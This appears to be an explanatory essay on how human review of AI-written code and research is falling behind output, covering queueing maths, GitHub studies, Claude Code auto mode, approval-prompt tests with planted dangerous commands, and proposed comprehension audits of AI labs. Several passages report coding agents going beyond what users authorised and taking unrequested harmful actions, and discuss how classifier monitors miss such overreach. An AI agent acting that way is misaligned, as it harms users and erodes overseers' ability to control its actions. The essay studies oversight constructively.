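The company's reviewers had also probably not reached a limit. The median reviewer did three reviews with comments a month throughout, which is hardly a full workload. The average was higher because a small number of people reviewed far more than everyone else, so a count of reviewers is a crude measure of capacity. The company had a target for merged pull requests but none for review, so the constant rate may have reflected habit.

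### What happens to the excess

When work arrives faster than people can review it, some of it waits, some goes unreviewed and some gets a less thorough review. The organisation can also slow production, but a company that has just ordered its producers to double their output is unlikely to do so.

Waiting is the least stable of these outcomes. A team that receives 100 changes a week and can review 80 adds 20 to its backlog every week. After a year the backlog is 1,040 changes, and a new one would wait 13 weeks. Waits become long even before arrivals exceed capacity, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait is

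u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. If a review takes 30 minutes, the average wait is half an hour for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. A manager who keeps reviewers fully occupied will therefore have a long queue, and the developers in it will have a reason to look for a way around it.

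Most of the extra pull requests at the software company did not get careful review. If the starting shares date from early 2025, the company later had 210 extra pull requests for every original 100. About 26 of them got a human review with comments, 96 were approved without comment and 88 got no human review.

AI-labelled pull requests waited about 15% longer than comparable ones for a first human review, and then took longer to merge. A queue would produce this pattern if a pull request had to wait again each time it went back to the reviewer, though AI-labelled changes may also have been harder to review.

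### The ceiling on speed

An organisation that insists on full review limits how much faster it can work. Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight for writing and two for review. If an AI tool reduces the writing time to nothing, the review still takes two hours, so a person can finish at most five times as many jobs. In general, if review takes a share *v* of the original time and AI makes the rest *A* times as fast, the gain is

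1 ÷ (v + (1 − v) ÷ A)

If *v* is a fifth, writing twice as fast gives a gain of 1.7 times, ten times as fast gives 3.6, and 100 times as fast gives 4.8. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. The economist Charles Jones has derived the same limit for an economy that automates some of its tasks.

The ceiling also gives the highest coverage possible at a given gain. If people did nothing but review, an organisation producing *G* times as much per person could cover at most 1 ÷ (*v·G*) of its output. With *v* at a fifth, a tenfold gain allows 50% coverage and a 20-fold gain allows 25%.

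Output can double without any loss of review coverage. Developers would spend 40% of their time on review instead of 20%, leaving 60% to write twice as much, which is possible if the tools make writing about 2.7 times as fast. The software company's records don't include how many hours its developers spent on review. If the share was near a fifth, the company could have doubled its output and kept its review coverage by having developers use some of the time they saved on writing to review each other's work.

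### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide evidence that human work holds back AI's gains. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. They followed both for 30 weeks.

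Developers using all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) changed 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (the packaged versions that users install).

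Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated from the autocomplete results how well extra code can stand in for missing human effort, and the answer was poorly. With their rounded estimates, if the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort doesn't change, the next stage produces

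(0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The model columns below apply this formula stage by stage, starting from the measured increase in lines of code.

| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Agents working alongside, measured | Agents working alongside, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | | 741% | |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
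| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, and releases by about 9%. Agents raised output by more than that at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that agents also help with the later stages. The human bottleneck has therefore moved closer to the finished product, and it may move further as tools improve.

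The good fit for autocomplete is weak support for the model because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match those same five figures. The release figures are the least certain in the study. They cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, and the gain was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents. Part of the measured effect may occur because developers adopt tools at busy times. When developers adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, their commits rose by 23%.

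The study doesn't measure review time, so it can't show how much of the bottleneck comes from review and how much from deciding what to build. In the model, AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it, but the software company merged nearly a third of its pull requests without any human review. Slow growth in releases may mean that developers on GitHub held back unreviewed work. If so, they could have reviewed a larger share of released software than the growth in code suggests.

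### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the broader argument that AI's capacity to do work will keep growing faster than people's capacity to verify it. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long an error takes to become apparent, which is milliseconds for code that doesn't compile and years for a bad investment. An experienced reviewer can anticipate the result and so needs less time. But if a reviewer with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification becomes more expensive.

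A company can safely hand a task to AI if the AI costs less than a person and checking its work costs less than the company is willing to spend. This condition is much like Deming's break-even rule. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that AI can do cheaply but that are too expensive to check. A company still gains by using AI for these tasks, because it keeps the savings while others bear part of the damage. The researchers expect the zone to grow as computing gets cheaper, because human time does not.

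They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work. Experts also help to replace themselves when companies train AI on their recorded judgements. In the coverage formula, *k* would then be negative. The effect on the half-life would be small at first. If volume doubles every seven months and capacity shrinks by 10% a year, coverage halves every 6.4 months instead of every seven. The greater loss would be in *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the most experienced people are the ones who can spot subtle errors.

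Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and do not estimate either cost. Part of their conclusion also follows from how they define verification. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running an automatic test on code, they count it as execution instead. Verification then includes only the checks machines can't do, so it can't speed up as machines improve. The open question is how quickly checks move from people to machines, and how many can't move at all.

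They name some forces that could help verification keep up with output, including software that condenses an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and simulated practice to replace lost junior work. They also want developers to build AI systems that default to cautious behaviour when nobody is checking them, which would reduce the need for review.

### Replies and the data that would decide them

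AI tools can increase *r*, for example by summarising a long change or pointing to its riskiest lines. But a single improvement only postpones the decline. If volume doubles every seven months, a tool that doubles each reviewer's speed delays it by seven months. Coverage holds steady only if reviewing speed keeps growing as fast as volume per reviewer. At the software company, commented reviews did not keep pace, despite its unlimited AI tools.

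An organisation could measure *r* by planting errors in a set of outputs and timing reviewers with and without the tool. A faster review counts as a gain only if reviewers still catch the same share of errors. The organisation would have to repeat the test every few months to see whether *r* keeps rising. The planted errors should include mistakes that the tool's model tends to make, because the tool may miss them too. Catalini and colleagues also warn about such shared blind spots.

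Better output also needs less checking, and an organisation doesn't have to hold coverage constant once the error rate falls below the break-even rate. How much the output must improve depends on whether the organisation cares about errors per output or total errors. Suppose reviewers can check 400 outputs a month and catch every error in them, and that 5% of outputs are wrong. At 1,000 outputs a month, 30 errors go uncaught, and if volume doubles and nothing else changes, 80 do.

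| Outputs per month | Coverage | Error rate that keeps escaped errors at 3% of outputs | Error rate that keeps escaped errors at 30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 3.75% | 1.9% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

A customer who receives one letter cares about the error rates in the middle column, which modest improvements in AI would achieve. For a regulator concerned with total harm, the last column matters more, and it requires the error rate to fall by more than half each time volume doubles. Regular elusion tests, like the samples lawyers take of unread documents, would show whether the error rate is falling fast enough.

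A count of outputs may exaggerate how much there is to review, because AI tools write wordier code and developers who can open a pull request with little effort may split their work into more pieces. The available evidence is mostly against splitting. Demirer and colleagues found no fall in lines per commit after developers adopted AI, and at the software company pull requests got longer. Wordier code still inflates any count of lines.

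Much of the extra output may also matter little because few people use it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. They measured use by the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months, which did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings in those three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Poor quality or customers' limited attention could explain this, but the study can't separate the two.

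If people review the software that others rely on and skip abandoned experiments, coverage weighted by use will fall much more slowly than coverage by item. A company could check this by recording, for each change it merges, whether a person reviewed it and how many customers run the code a year later.

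## Coding agents and the AI laboratories' own work

A coding agent takes hundreds of small actions before it delivers a change ready to merge. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and sometimes hands work to other agents. A developer can check each action before it happens, follow the session (one continuous stretch of work with the agent), read the finished code change, or judge the whole project at the end.

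Suppose agents build a billing page in 40 sessions, taking 8,000 actions and opening 25 pull requests. The developer follows four short sessions and approves all 400 actions in them, reads 15 of the pull requests, and tries the finished page.

| Unit of review | Total | Inspected | Coverage | Error that a check at this level can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | A command that deletes the wrong files |
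| Session | 40 | 4 | 10% | An agent that works on the wrong fix for an hour |
| Pull request | 25 | 15 | 60% | A faulty line before release |
| Project | 1 | 1 | 100% | A page that doesn't do what customers need |

Larger units of work are easier to cover, but the review comes later. If a command deleted the customer database on the second day, reading every pull request on the tenth would not restore it.

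### From approving actions to interrupting them

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default. Users could also let the agent run without any manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it do so in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions did in over 40%.

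Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. They may or may not have been watching closely during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

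A person can realistically watch a coding agent work through the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Anthropic sees individual tool calls, such as a request to run a program, from software that other companies build on its models, but it doesn't see whole sessions. It had Claude classify 998,481 of these calls, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but was nearly always correct when it reported none, so Anthropic treats the estimate as an upper bound. A person can also be involved without inspecting the action. However, a customer's staff may review the finished work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

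Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on harder tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, probably in part because harder tasks take more steps. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a company's software could recognise those calls, it could ask a person to approve only them, about eight in every 1,000, which is few enough to read properly.

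### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither gives the sample or period, so the increase may come from a different way of counting. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they do object when deciding what to build.

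A low rejection rate alone can't show how careful users are, so Anthropic ran a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides which actions to allow, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

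| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Nominal coverage of the planted commands was 100%, but effective coverage was about 14%. In Deming's formula, a catch rate that low makes the break-even error rate more than seven times as high. Adding a person's approval to the software's check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught 5% of the commands the software let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

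Testers also became less attentive with repetition, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on other people's code, which probably made them less careful than owners would be. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. The company that designed the study was also deciding whether to make auto mode its default. The gap is large enough that ordinary bias is unlikely to explain all of it, but an independent repeat with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

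The acceptance rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

### Supervising by exception

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside its project folder without a check. An AI classifier judges riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer alternative. The software brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

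This is exception-based review, and exceptions are rare. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, so a session would need roughly 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks by mistake. Humans therefore review almost no individual actions by design, and the user's protection depends on how much the classifier misses.

In an early test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Lawyers face the same gap when they measure recall only on documents that somebody read. Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully approves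 every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that shared their data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mode from differences in the work.

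With fewer prompts, people mostly see the agent's work as finished code. At Nuro, which uses auto mode, agents run experiments overnight and leave pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. According to Anthropic, business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Reviewers who had read every pull request and kept reading the same number would then read 80% of them.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

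The companies that build these agents also use them to write their own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Other software wrote some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth.

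In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but it still means more code to read. If review took a fifth of engineers' time in 2024, engineers who now did nothing but review could read at most about 63% of the code at the same depth. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes, and reports that code review has already become "a new bottleneck".

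An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai. All of these bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so the result is good evidence that the tool catches bugs those checks miss. The test can't show how many bugs human reviewers catch that the tool would miss, which a company would need to know before replacing its reviewers.

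Anthropic also rates how much of its research work AI does. Bodkin and colleagues report that, according to the company, as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the work. More than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A human therefore approves all of the work in the 26%, but may not review it carefully, since a six-second approval would meet the definition.

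OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is working toward a system by March 2028 that could set its own research questions with less supervision. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and the success figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of a human researcher, which measures how long agents run, not how much useful work they do.

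A drop in interventions is as ambiguous as a low refusal rate. At Anthropic, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents are the natural explanation, but Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, so these figures don't rule out the possibility that users became less attentive.

Almost all of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and none measures review coverage. *When AI builds itself* doesn't give the share of merged changes that a person read, how long reviewers spent, or how often they commented. The OpenAI measures that Bodkin and colleagues list, such as productivity, experiment speed and task success, don't include human review of merged code either. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai has said that AI generates 75% of new code and that engineers approve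 it, which is a claim about nominal coverage.

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. His account may indicate what the missing figures would show, but one researcher's habits don't establish a rate for a whole company. Outside scrutiny has begun with the pace of research. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

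### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which outside auditors sample finished research work and question the people responsible for it. The auditors review work by contribution, meaning a piece of work that has a purpose and a person or team accountable for it, such as a change to how a company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs and many pull requests, so the audit reviews the project as a whole.

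Auditors work inside the laboratory for months, follow its progress and choose what to examine, partly at random and partly because of signs of trouble. They study the code, experiments and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why. The auditors look for evidence that someone had this understanding when the team approved the work.

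A team can pass, pass on condition that it closes specific gaps, or fail. A failure pauses the release of any system that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem, and repeated failures can force the company to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal to a review board.

Between audits, the auditors would track five kinds of evidence about how much attention people pay:

| Measure | What auditors would look for | How it could mislead |
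|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concretely people tell agents what to build | Another model may have written the instructions |
| Interaction depth | Whether people probe, question and redirect the agent | People may only be reacting to failed tests |
| Inspection | How often and how long people look at the output | An open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading |
| Documentation | Whether documents are complete and accurate, and how far people revise them | Agents can write good documents that nobody reads |
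| Review | How often, how fast and with how many comments people review code | A quick approval may follow a careful reading elsewhere |

Most of these measures need the companies' private logs, and nobody has tried them at an AI laboratory. Only review has been measured so far, in the open-source projects where comments per line fell by roughly half. Bodkin and colleagues propose using the measures to decide where to look and checking them against audit results.

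One proposal is to start with a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. If auditors recognised only half of the failures, that chance would drop to about 68%. Even if all 22 teams passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%. The pilot would take about 1,000 auditor hours, or 45 per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would almost certainly occupy two auditors for a year.

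### Objections to comprehension audits

The proposed test asks for deep understanding only of design, software and process, and for familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody can fully do that for a large neural network. A team could therefore pass without knowing why its model does something dangerous.

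Teams could also cram before the meeting. Short notice, follow-up questions and a check of the original records should make this harder. Some cramming might help, because a team that studies its own work in case of an audit does some of the missing review, though possibly after the code is in use.

A company might blame a junior engineer for a system that no one could have followed. Bodkin and colleagues want the whole team to be responsible, with no effect on anyone's performance review. That may be hard to maintain when a failed audit delays a release and everyone knows whose work caused it.

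Auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access may be reluctant to fail it, and competition gives laboratories a reason to weaken the test. The proposed remedy is for governments to require audits and to keep laboratories from choosing their auditors. Until governments do this, audits would depend on laboratories granting access voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work.

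Some researchers would let AI systems check AI research without any human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can help people but can't replace their understanding until somebody makes a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, a classifier was far better than people at catching dangerous actions. But it only had to judge single commands against what a user had asked for, not whether a month of research was sound. The result is therefore a good argument against making people approve every action, but a much weaker one against asking them to understand a project.

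The case for human understanding is also incomplete, because a team might explain a training change fluently and still miss a fault that an agent had slipped into it. A laboratory would therefore need to test teams with planted faults as well as audits. Some evidence suggests that AI help puts the underlying skills at risk. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they weren't significantly faster on average.

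If the pilot found no gaps, staff might understand their work well, or the auditors might be unable to detect gaps. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot couldn't distinguish these explanations. A laboratory could test the auditors by sending some engineers to meetings about work they hadn't done, with the review board's knowledge but not the auditors', and counting how many passed.
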